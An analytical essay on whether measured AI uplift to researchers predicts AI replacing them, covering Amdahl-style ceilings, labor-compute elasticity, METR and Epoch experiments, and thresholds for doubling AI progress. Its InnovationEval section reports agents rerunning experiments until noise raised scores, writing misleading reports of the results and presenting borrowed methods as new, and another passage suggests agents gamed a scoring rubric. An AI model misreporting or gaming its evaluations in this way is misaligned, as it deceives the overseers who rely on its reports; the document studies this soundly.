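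When compute is plentiful in this model, adding more always increases output if it goes to autonomous AI, but adds nothing if it goes to co-pilots, because there is nobody left for them to advise. Several well-known studies found that AI helps the weakest performers most, but Ide and Talamàs warn that these studies looked at co-pilots and that the findings may not extend to AI that works independently. In their model, autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people.

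The same thing can happen with agents that are slower than people. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and enough chips to run 10,000 agents, each working at half a person's pace. The researchers do nothing but supervise, and the lab can use only as many agents as they can oversee.

| Human attention per agent-hour | Agents in use | Equivalent number of unassisted researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 400 | 200 |
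| 3 minutes | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 36 seconds | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| None | 10,000 | 5,000 |

In the top row, the lab has an uplift of 2 and 9,600 agents' worth of idle chips. In the bottom row, it gets 50 times as much work done as its original staff could do, and it no longer needs them. In every row, each agent takes twice as long as a person to finish a project. Most of the gain comes before supervision reaches zero, because once an agent needs only 36 seconds of attention per hour, the number of chips limits how much work the lab gets done.

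A version of the upper limit does hold for the whole lab. If the 9,600 idle agents could do good research unattended, the lab would presumably start them, and its uplift would be far above 2. A low uplift across a lab is therefore some evidence that its current AI can't replace its researchers. This evidence is weaker if the lab has few spare chips or hasn't reorganized its work, and it doesn't apply to the next model. Studies of individual workers can't provide it, because unattended agents take up nobody's working hours.

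How soon supervision stops being the limit depends on how far labs trust their agents, as well as on what the agents can do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of checking that work falls much less because checking takes human time. They expect competition to push firms into running agents that nobody checks, and they warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. A lab could therefore move to the bottom row of the table before its agents were good enough. It would then be running 10,000 agents but getting far fewer sound results than 5,000 researchers would produce.

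Copies also need different things to do. Economists, including Davidson and Houlden, usually allow for duplicated effort by assuming that each doubling of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor, which is less than two. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that this would let a large enough staff make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one improvement before they can build on it. He proposes that useful research effort equals the smaller of the available effort and the amount that current tools can divide up and coordinate.

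If the lab's tools could coordinate only 1,000 agents, it would get the work of 500 researchers, five times its original staff instead of 50 times. Trammell expects the limit on coordination to be higher for agents than for people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs. But the copies also share biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would. The lab's need for chips to run experiments is a separate limit.

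### The ceiling set by the remaining human work

As long as people still have to do part of the research, that part limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and people must do a share s of the original work at their old speed. If AI makes everything else k times faster, then

U = 1/[s + (1−s)/k]

As k grows, U approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. This is Amdahl's law, which *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces to a 1967 paper on parallel processors. If AI automates 90% of the work, s is 0.1 and the uplift cannot exceed 10. Getting close to that limit requires very fast AI. If the automated work goes only ten times faster, the uplift is 5.3.

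Automating the last tenth of the work raises the maximum speed-up more than automating any other tenth. Automating half of the work allows a speed-up of at most 2x, and automating 90% allows at most 10x, but automating all of it removes this limit.

Fixed proportions are the harshest case. If σ is above zero, researchers can make up for scarce human work with more of what AI does cheaply, for example by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. For σ below 1, the ceiling becomes

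(1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

and at σ = 1 or above there is no ceiling, even if people still have to do some of the work.

| Share of work left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 16 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |

Data on assisted researchers barely narrow down this limit. With Nate Rush's corrections, Anthropic's code figures are compatible both with a σ of 0.23, which would limit the speed-up from 90% automation to about 20-fold, and with a σ above 1, which would imply no limit.

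Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers a research team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, with σ at 0.5 and a third of the money initially going to machines. If the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If infinitely capable AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress would be 4 times as fast. If it took over 90% of those tasks, progress would be 225 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it was at the tasks machines already do.

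Removing the ceiling doesn't make research infinitely fast, though. Jones also considers machines that take over every human task but are no better at the new tasks than at their old ones. If the machines start out doing half of all tasks for a third of the budget, progress again becomes only 2.25 times as fast. Once AI has replaced the researchers, the speed of research depends on how good the AI is and how much of it the lab can run.

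Jones gives several reasons for thinking that σ is low. The best comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But the study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

He also points out that a computer can run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has sped up far less. We can't tell from this example whether bottlenecks are strong or mild, because automating a small share of the work does little unless σ is well above 1. A lifetime is about 40 million minutes, but if regressions were originally 5% of the work, the formula gives an uplift of only 2.4 even at σ = 1.

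He associates Amdahl's law with σ = 0.5, because the speed of a computer system is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. At that σ, the ceiling on the speed-up is 1/s if each task keeps its original share of the budget. But in his model the team moves money to the slow tasks, which raises the ceiling to 1/s². For a researcher who needs every task in fixed proportions, the ceiling is 1/s even after all of the saved time moves to the remaining work.

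### A sudden jump or a long wait?

Small gains today can be followed by a large jump soon, even if AI improves at a constant rate. Suppose that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, that AI does its tasks very quickly, and that it takes over another tenth of the original work each year. Uplift reaches 2 after five years and 10 after nine, and after ten years the work needs no people.

Uplift can be even less informative if doing one task makes people better at another. Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it. AI then writes the code instantly, but she takes twice as long to debug code she didn't write. She still works eight hours, so her uplift is 1 although AI does half of her old job. If AI learns to debug too, the eight hours drop to almost nothing. The example follows a remark by Trammell in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task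 productivity* (2026). His paper *Workflows and Automation* argues more generally that when tasks are linked in this way, automating the first few adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In the ten-step job, raising AI's success rate per step from 0.4 to 0.5 gains nothing, because checking and repeating single steps takes at least as much work as doing them by hand. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the uplift, and the best arrangement changes from two chains of five steps to one chain of ten. They also find signs of chaining in real jobs, where AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighboring ones.

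*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which output is the product of the quality of each task, so doing one task badly spoils the whole result. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of a person's work on each equals the share of the day they spend on it. A person working alone splits the day evenly and produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

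| Quality of AI's work on either task | Person and AI do one task each | AI does both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a quality of 0.4, the AI is worse than the person at both tasks, but it still raises output by 60% because the person can concentrate on one. At 0.9, the two together produce 3.6 times what the person would alone but only 11% more than the AI would alone, so the uplift is highest when the person is least needed.

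Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that when a machine takes over a task, the result can look like augmentation at the level of the occupation. He and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because their remaining tasks become more valuable. High pay for researchers would therefore not be a sign that AI was far from replacing them.

AI may take a long time to replace researchers because the remaining tasks may be the most expensive to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of making AI more accurate, using computer vision as an example. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. Firms therefore often do best to automate part of a task and permanently pay people to do the rest. In the paper's model, it is worthwhile for a single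 firm to automate only about 11% of the labor cost of tasks that involve vision.

AI labs have much stronger reasons to pay for the last bit of accuracy. Li and colleagues find that automation becomes worthwhile for many more tasks when developers can spread the cost over many users, and a lab could use one good AI researcher on all of its projects. The firms in their model gain only the wages they save, but a lab would also gain faster research, which could be worth far more than its payroll.

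A better reason to expect a long wait is that the share of human work may not shrink as AI takes over tasks. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers vastly improved some key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools can create new work for people. If AI research follows the same pattern, s could stay near one half for years while AI keeps taking over tasks. An uplift of 2 would then be close to the most that assisted researchers could achieve with fixed proportions. In the programmer's case, by contrast, an uplift of 1 was the last measurement before AI could do the whole job.

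## How do people, AI alone and people with AI compare on the same work?

Ideally, an experiment on how assistance relates to replacement would give the same job to people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI, and score all the results the same way. It would also test whether people with AI always do at least as well as AI alone, which is the assumption behind treating uplift as an upper limit. Few experiments include all three groups, and most compare only two. One of the most careful recent designs compares two AI models, each with a person in charge.

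### Two models, one training script

In METR's pilot of November 2026, every participant had either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and worked on the same slow fine-tuning script. Nobody had to give up AI, and METR chose the task, so the pilot avoids the problem that spoiled METR's successor trial, where some developers and tasks were missing from the sample.

However, the resulting speed-up of 1.8 is the uplift from Fable 5 divided by the uplift from Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 did this job 1.5 times as fast as they would have without AI, then people with Fable 5 did it 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, the uplift from Fable 5 was only 1.8.

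The ratio also depends on the target METR chose, which was the result the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight hours. The easy improvements to a slow script usually come early, and once progress levels off, a small difference in quality becomes a large difference in time. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had made the script 5.0 times faster after four hours and 5.2 times faster after eight, while the Fable 5 group was always 4% ahead. The Fable 5 group would then reach 5.2 in four hours instead of eight, which counts as a speed-up of 2.

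The pilot gives a hint about what Fable 5 could do alone. METR counted only active human time, so if Fable 5 could have reached the bar unattended, a participant could have typed instructions and waited, using only a few minutes of counted time. Participants took about 4.4 hours, perhaps because Fable 5 needed their guidance. But they were trying to get the fastest script they could in eight hours, not to save their own time, so they may have kept working on things that Fable 5 would have handled. Telling these explanations apart would require an unattended run on the same script, scored in the same way.

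METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies, and presents it mainly as a trial of the method.

An accidental experiment in ordinary work, studied by Yining Hua of Harvard, gave a very different result. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks developers who had used it in Claude Code had to use older models, mostly Opus 4.8. The switch barely changed how much of their work was merged, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Five model upgrades during 2026 had no reliable effect either, while starting to use a coding agent at all had a much larger effect.

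Both results could be right. Opus 4.8 is a later model than Opus 4.6, so the developers lost less than the difference that METR measured. They could also work longer hours or pick easier jobs for a few weeks, and a change usually has to wait for another person's review, however fast the developer wrote it. METR's design holds the job fixed and counts the hours, so none of these factors can hide a speed-up in its results. Hua's evidence is observational and covers a narrow group, but it is a reason to be cautious about using 1.8 in a model of a whole lab, because a real gain on one job may not show up in the amount of work that gets merged.

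### Unattended AI against skilled people

Other experiments compare AI alone with people alone, without testing people with AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests of this kind. On coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or outperform the skilled people METR tested. On new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best models of March 2025.

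At that horizon, the AI succeeds in only half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so anyone who wants to use the results has to find out which attempts failed.

The results are weaker on tasks that require judgment, although Kinniment and colleagues find improvement there too. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its staff's job, and the staff scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

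METR had used a similar mix of tasks in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026). The five tasks included a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. The contest is scored by training time, but we can only judge how well somebody has assessed an argument from people's ratings. Lorica notes that METR's assessment of Anthropic also relies largely on tasks with clear answers.

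Whether people or AI do better can depend on how much time they have. In 2024, METR gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research engineering problems, called RE-Bench, under the same conditions. For each problem, both got a starting solution, a machine with one to six high-end chips, and a way to score their progress. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents did best by making many short attempts and keeping the best one, while people made better use of long stretches.

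Whether AI or people did better at research engineering depended on the time budget, even with the same AI systems and the same seven problems. A forecaster who needed one number for the productivity of an AI researcher relative to a human one would have had to pick a time budget first. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but this problem with the comparison remains.

People who can show how long a job takes without AI are also getting harder to find. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most software engineers now depend so heavily on language models that, without them, they work more slowly than engineers used to. Its example is a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and takes them 20 now.

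This would distort both kinds of data. An AI that succeeds at that task half the time has a time horizon of eight hours by the old measurement and 20 hours by the new one, even though it hasn't improved. If an engineer finishes the task in five hours with AI, the uplift is 1.6 against the 2024 baseline but 4 against today's. The larger figure correctly describes what would happen if a lab lost its AI tomorrow, but it overstates how much more research the lab does than it would have done if AI had never existed.

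### Asking AI to repeat a human discovery

Making code faster is a small part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that covers nearly a whole project, from having the idea to running and analyzing the experiments. An AI agent has to invent a technique for post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch then compares the agent's technique with one from a recent paper that the agent has never seen.

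The paper in this first round introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access, and asked each for a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out the parts of the method that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

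Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and the transcripts include reasoning that this was misleading. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented old or useless methods as new. People at Epoch had to check everything, so the agents' work took human time even though no human took part in the research.

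Epoch tested whether the earlier models lacked only the idea by running newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. The older Fable 5 didn't match the original even when Epoch gave it the full text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

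Epoch concludes that AI is far from automating AI research, but stresses that recent models do much better than those of a year earlier. The test supports the conclusion for these models, but it is demanding. SDPO is a success that its inventors chose to publish, and nobody knows how many other ideas failed, at their lab or elsewhere. If Epoch had given a typical researcher 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions, that person might well have failed too. A fair test of replacement would compare the agents with several such researchers rather than with one successful paper.

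Epoch also tested six AI models on real tasks from its own staff's work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. This was a direct test of whether AI could substitute for staff, and none of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. They may still be useful as assistants, since a report that an employer would reject could save its eventual author several hours.

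### Why AI wins some of these comparisons and loses others

One explanation is that AI does well when a computer can check the answer and badly when a person has to judge it. METR's results fit this explanation, but InnovationEval's don't quite fit, because the agents there had a score to beat and could measure it.

An agent that is speeding up a script can time a new version within minutes and usually tell whether it is faster. An agent that is inventing a training method has no such quick, accurate score. It has to train a model to find out whether the method works, and any improvement may be smaller than the random variation between runs. 3,000 GPU-hours isn't enough for many such tests. Rerunning the same method until the score goes up would achieve little on a task where the score hardly varies.

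The same explanation applies to Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising strong ones. This was an open research problem, yet the Claude agents did far better than the human researchers. People had written a scoring rubric, so the agents could keep trying to raise their score. If they became very good at raising the score but somewhat less good at solving the problem, that would also explain why their result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

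The explanation is tentative because these experiments used different models and differed in many other ways. If it is right, the automated share of research, f, depends on how much of the work people can turn into problems that can be scored quickly and reliably. A lab could then raise f by building better tests, even without a better model.

### From a success rate to a speed-up

OpenAI has published a simple way to convert the success rate from AI-only runs into the kind of speed-up reported in studies of assisted people. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected work tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare AI's results with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The tasks took professionals about 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a result took about 109 minutes.

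Let H be the time a person needs to do the task, M the time the AI runs, R the time a person needs to review the AI's result, and w the chance that the result is good enough. If the person lets AI try once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1−w)·H

If the person instead keeps asking AI for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is

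(M + R)/w

GPT-5's result was at least as good as the professional's about 39% of the time and took about four and a half minutes to produce. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as a person if only its running time is counted. Suppose an office has 100 such tasks, which would take its staff 673 hours without AI. The AI runs for 7.5 hours, and the staff spend 182 hours reviewing its results and about 412 hours redoing 61 of the tasks from scratch. The total is about 601 hours, so the speed-up is 1.12. With repeated attempts, it is about 1.4.

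The figure of 90 is consistent with the upper limit that uplift sets on AI alone, because AI alone didn't meet the standard on 61 of the 100 tasks.

The table applies the two formulas to other success rates, keeping AI's running time the same. The last two columns are for the case where checking takes only 5% as long as doing the task, as it might for code with good automatic tests.

| Chance that AI's result is good enough | Slow review, one attempt | Slow review, repeated attempts | Quick check, one attempt | Quick check, repeated attempts |
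|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.97 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 39% | 1.12 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 71% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 12 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 15 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 16 | 16 |

In December 2025 OpenAI reported a success rate of about 71% for GPT-5.2, which would raise the one-attempt speed-up to 1.8 if reviewing still took as long. The 50% row applies to any AI working on tasks at its time horizon. If reviewing takes as long as it did in GDPval, a model with a 27-hour horizon speeds up 27-hour tasks by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. If the tasks come with good tests, the factor could be 8.

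The table has a speed-up of 1.8 three times, at success rates of 50% and 71% and with both kinds of review. The speed-up therefore isn't enough to work out how often AI would succeed alone, unless we also know how long people spend checking and what they do after a failure. A study could record both quite easily.

In the last row, AI never fails, so it could replace the person. With slow review, the measured speed-up would still be only 3.6, because the person keeps checking work that is always right.

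The formulas make the strong assumption that a failed result is worthless, although people often repair one. If the office could fix each failed result in half the time it takes to start again, the speed-up from GPT-5 would be 1.7 instead of 1.12. The formulas also don't account for people learning which tasks to give to AI. Staff who could tell in advance which 39 of the 100 tasks would succeed, and did the rest by hand, would get a speed-up of about 1.4 from a single attempt at each.

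The columns for repeated attempts are probably too optimistic because they assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that fails because it can't do a task will mostly keep failing. If AI always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half, repeated attempts only waste reviewing time, and the single-attempt figure is better.

All of the figures also assume that reviewers can tell good work from bad. InnovationEval gives reason to doubt this for research, or at least to expect slow reviews. A reviewer who trusted Fable 5's write-up would have recorded an improvement when there was none.

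### When the person makes the result worse

People who review AI's work can also reject correct results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

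When people alone did better than AI alone, the combination tended to beat both, but when AI did better, adding a person tended to lower the score. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73% and the combination 90%. A plausible reason is that people who know a subject well are better at judging when to overrule the AI.

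If this pattern holds for AI research, studies of assisted researchers will start to understate what AI can do alone just as it becomes good enough to replace people.

There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 0.23 directly to research. Most of the experiments tested decisions, such as classifying an image or making a forecast, and the losses occurred in those. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, tended to show gains, but they made up only about a tenth of the data. Research involves both kinds of task, such as choosing the next experiment and writing code. The AI systems were also far weaker than present ones. In many of the experiments, a person had to give the final answer, so participants couldn't hand the whole job to the AI.

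A later experiment with language models found a much larger loss. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people using any other source they chose, such as a search engine.

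The participants were not experts, and an AI researcher is much better at questioning a coding agent than most people are at questioning a chatbot about symptoms. But the reason the participants did worse than the models alone matters for research too. Bean and colleagues gave the models the full written description when testing them alone. The participants had to work out which symptoms to mention, and they often left out important ones. They also sometimes ignored a correct suggestion.

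The 95% score therefore reflects the work of both the AI and the person who wrote the task description. The same is true of every AI-only run on research. METR wrote the tasks on which models match skilled people, and Epoch chose post-training as the problem, supplied the baseline and decided what counted as an improvement. In a lab without researchers, AI would also have to do that work, and an experiment that starts from a finished task description can't measure how well it would.

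## How much does faster research labor speed up AI progress when compute is limited?

If a lab's researchers work four times as fast, its models will improve less than four times as fast, because the researchers still have to wait for experiments and part of each new model's improvement comes from a bigger training run, which needs more chips no matter how fast they work. To convert researcher uplift into the pace of AI progress, a forecaster has to decide how much labor matters compared with compute. Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace range from about 5x to about 40x.

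### From faster researchers to better models

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked through the conversion in April 2026, while trying to understand what Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure would mean if it were true. He assumes that a lab with researchers X times as fast and X times as much compute for experiments would do research X times as fast. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this means that the exponents on labor and compute add up to 1. His guess is

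research speed = U^0.55 · C^0.45

where U is researcher uplift and C is the factor by which experiment compute has grown. If compute stays fixed, an uplift of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast.

Research speed here covers only the improvement of algorithms. Greenblatt thinks that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from scaling up training runs. Faster researchers speed up only the first part, so

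pace of AI progress = ⅔ · (research speed) + ⅓

An uplift of 4 therefore gives a pace of about 1.75. Doubling the pace requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse.

| Exponent on labor | Research speed at an uplift of 4 | Pace of AI progress at an uplift of 4 | Uplift that doubles research speed | Uplift that doubles the pace of AI progress |
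|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 10 | 21 |

So even if everybody at Anthropic agreed that the uplift was exactly 4, the company's pace of progress might have more than doubled or risen by only a third. At Greenblatt's guess of an uplift of 1.55, the middle row gives a pace of 1.18.

The formula holds experiment compute fixed, but AI assistants need chips too. If a lab uses a fifth of its experiment compute to run them, an uplift of 4 makes research 1.94 times as fast instead of 2.15. Greenblatt also doesn't account for improvements getting harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, and he trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

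### Why the thresholds range from 3.5 to 40

Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa finds that an uplift of 3.5 times would double research speed alone. Overall progress would then be only 1.67 times as fast, because bigger training runs would contribute the same as before. His figure is therefore consistent with Greenblatt's 5.3, which is the uplift needed to double overall progress.

But Kwa compares his 3.5 with Anthropic's official threshold, and 5.3 is the better number for that comparison. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly be caused by AI, rather than by more compute or other inputs.

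As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's model, which has AI take over coding and research judgment step by step, would need an uplift of about 8. His own formula would give 8 if the exponent on labor were 0.44, which is well within his range.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a productivity uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Its staff survey put the observed uplift at 4, which suggests a threshold of about 40. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this estimate. His formula implies that an uplift of 40 would make progress 5.4 times as fast, and he would have to cut its exponent on labor to about 0.25 for that uplift to only double the pace.

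He suggests a more charitable reading, in which Anthropic expects progress to double when its survey answers average 40, whatever those answers measure. He thinks this would be reasonable, but that the company should say so. This reading only partly closes the gap between the two thresholds. If the true uplift was 1.55 when the survey gave 4, multiplying both by ten gives a true uplift of 15.5 at a survey average of 40, which is still about three times Greenblatt's threshold. Anthropic may have a model of AI progress that justifies a high threshold, but it hasn't published one.

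This kind of threshold can also miss a lot of acceleration. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which alone raises research input about 1.6-fold a year, and that this growth doesn't count towards Anthropic's threshold. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times its present level, but AI would be responsible for only a factor of 2.

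### Two estimates from the same four labs

Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute at σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity and got two estimates, 2.58 and −0.10, on either side of 1.

They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If K is research compute, H headcount, w the wage and r the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will choose

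ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If the lab responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2, and if it keeps compute per employee the same, σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period and labs used far more of it per employee.

But frontier models were growing at the same time, and with them the cost of a realistic experiment. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

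E = x · (research compute)/(training compute)

The factor x describes how well researchers can learn from small runs. If they can reliably extrapolate from a run that uses a thousandth of a frontier model's compute, x is 1,000.

Whether labor and compute appear to be substitutes or complements can depend on how compute is measured. In a made-up example, wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a frontier model needs 100 times as much compute as before. Relative to labor, a unit of compute is now 20 times cheaper, but an experiment at frontier scale is five times more expensive. Meanwhile, the lab spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If compute is measured in chips, the lab has shifted spending towards the input that became cheaper, so the two inputs are substitutes. They are complements if it is measured in frontier-scale experiments, because the lab is then spending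 a larger share on something that became more expensive, which implies that it can't easily use labor instead.

Whitfill and Wu give a reason to favor each version. The data for raw compute are better. But adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

However, the version with experiments has a serious weakness in its data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. They warn that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed, and that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Because of the fixed ratio, training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, as an explanatory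 variable and, divided by three, as part of the outcome. This almost guaranteed a very good fit, and the −0.10 estimate comes from the remaining variation.

The other data are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Within two standard errors, using the larger of those reported, σ is between about 1.3 and 3.9 for raw compute and could be as high as 0.7 for experiments. These ranges still don't overlap, so more precise data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily settle which version is right.

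For a lab whose research labor comes from AI, a lot depends on the answer. In Whitfill and Wu's model, software quality A improves at a rate of

θ · A^φ · F^λ

where F is the combined input of labor and compute, θ sets the scale, φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. Let γ be the weight on compute. With compute fixed and AI able to do all research, progress becomes explosive if

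- φ > 1, when σ is below 1
- φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, when σ is 1
- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1.

With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.45, whether progress explodes depends on how easily labor can replace compute. If the two are substitutes, progress explodes because φ + λ is 1.3, above the threshold of 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, φ + λ(1 − γ) is 0.94, slightly below the threshold. If they are complements, φ alone must exceed 1, and 0.5 is far too low. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

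### The dispute between Epoch and Forethought

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that limited compute will hold research back, because ideas need to be tested and a lab with a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of convincing tests. On this view σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is below 1, as are most estimates of the elasticity between labor and capital in the wider economy.

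The table keeps Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and changes only σ. Compute stays fixed.

| σ between labor and compute | Research speed, labor 4 times as fast | Research speed, labor 1,000 times as fast | Highest possible research speed | Uplift that doubles the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 11 | 24 | 6.4 |
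| 1 | 2.1 | 45 | No limit | 5.3 |
| 2.58 | 2.5 | 380 | No limit | 4.1 |

The last column shows how the competing thresholds could reflect different values of σ. A σ of 0.7, a modest bottleneck, gives the threshold of 8 that Greenblatt attributes to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's threshold of 40 would require a σ of about 0.55. At 0.5, no amount of AI labor could double the pace of AI progress.

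Forethought's reply, mainly the work of Tom Davidson, starts from his objection that the economic estimates come from roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, not thousandfold ones. A factory that doubles its workers but not its machines would use the machines in much the same way, whereas a lab with a thousand times as much research labor could reorganize its research around small experiments, check every design for errors before using any compute, and work on improvements that need few tests. Forethought therefore uses a Cobb-Douglas function in its simulations.

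Whitfill and Wu's data somewhat support this reply. They assume that the number of frontier experiments hardly changed over ten years. If that is right, and such experiments and labor were perfect complements, then the labs' many new researchers contributed nothing, which is hard to believe given how much the labs paid them. A defender of the bottleneck could answer that researchers got better at learning from small runs, so the number of useful experiments did grow. But AI systems that replace researchers might get better at this too.

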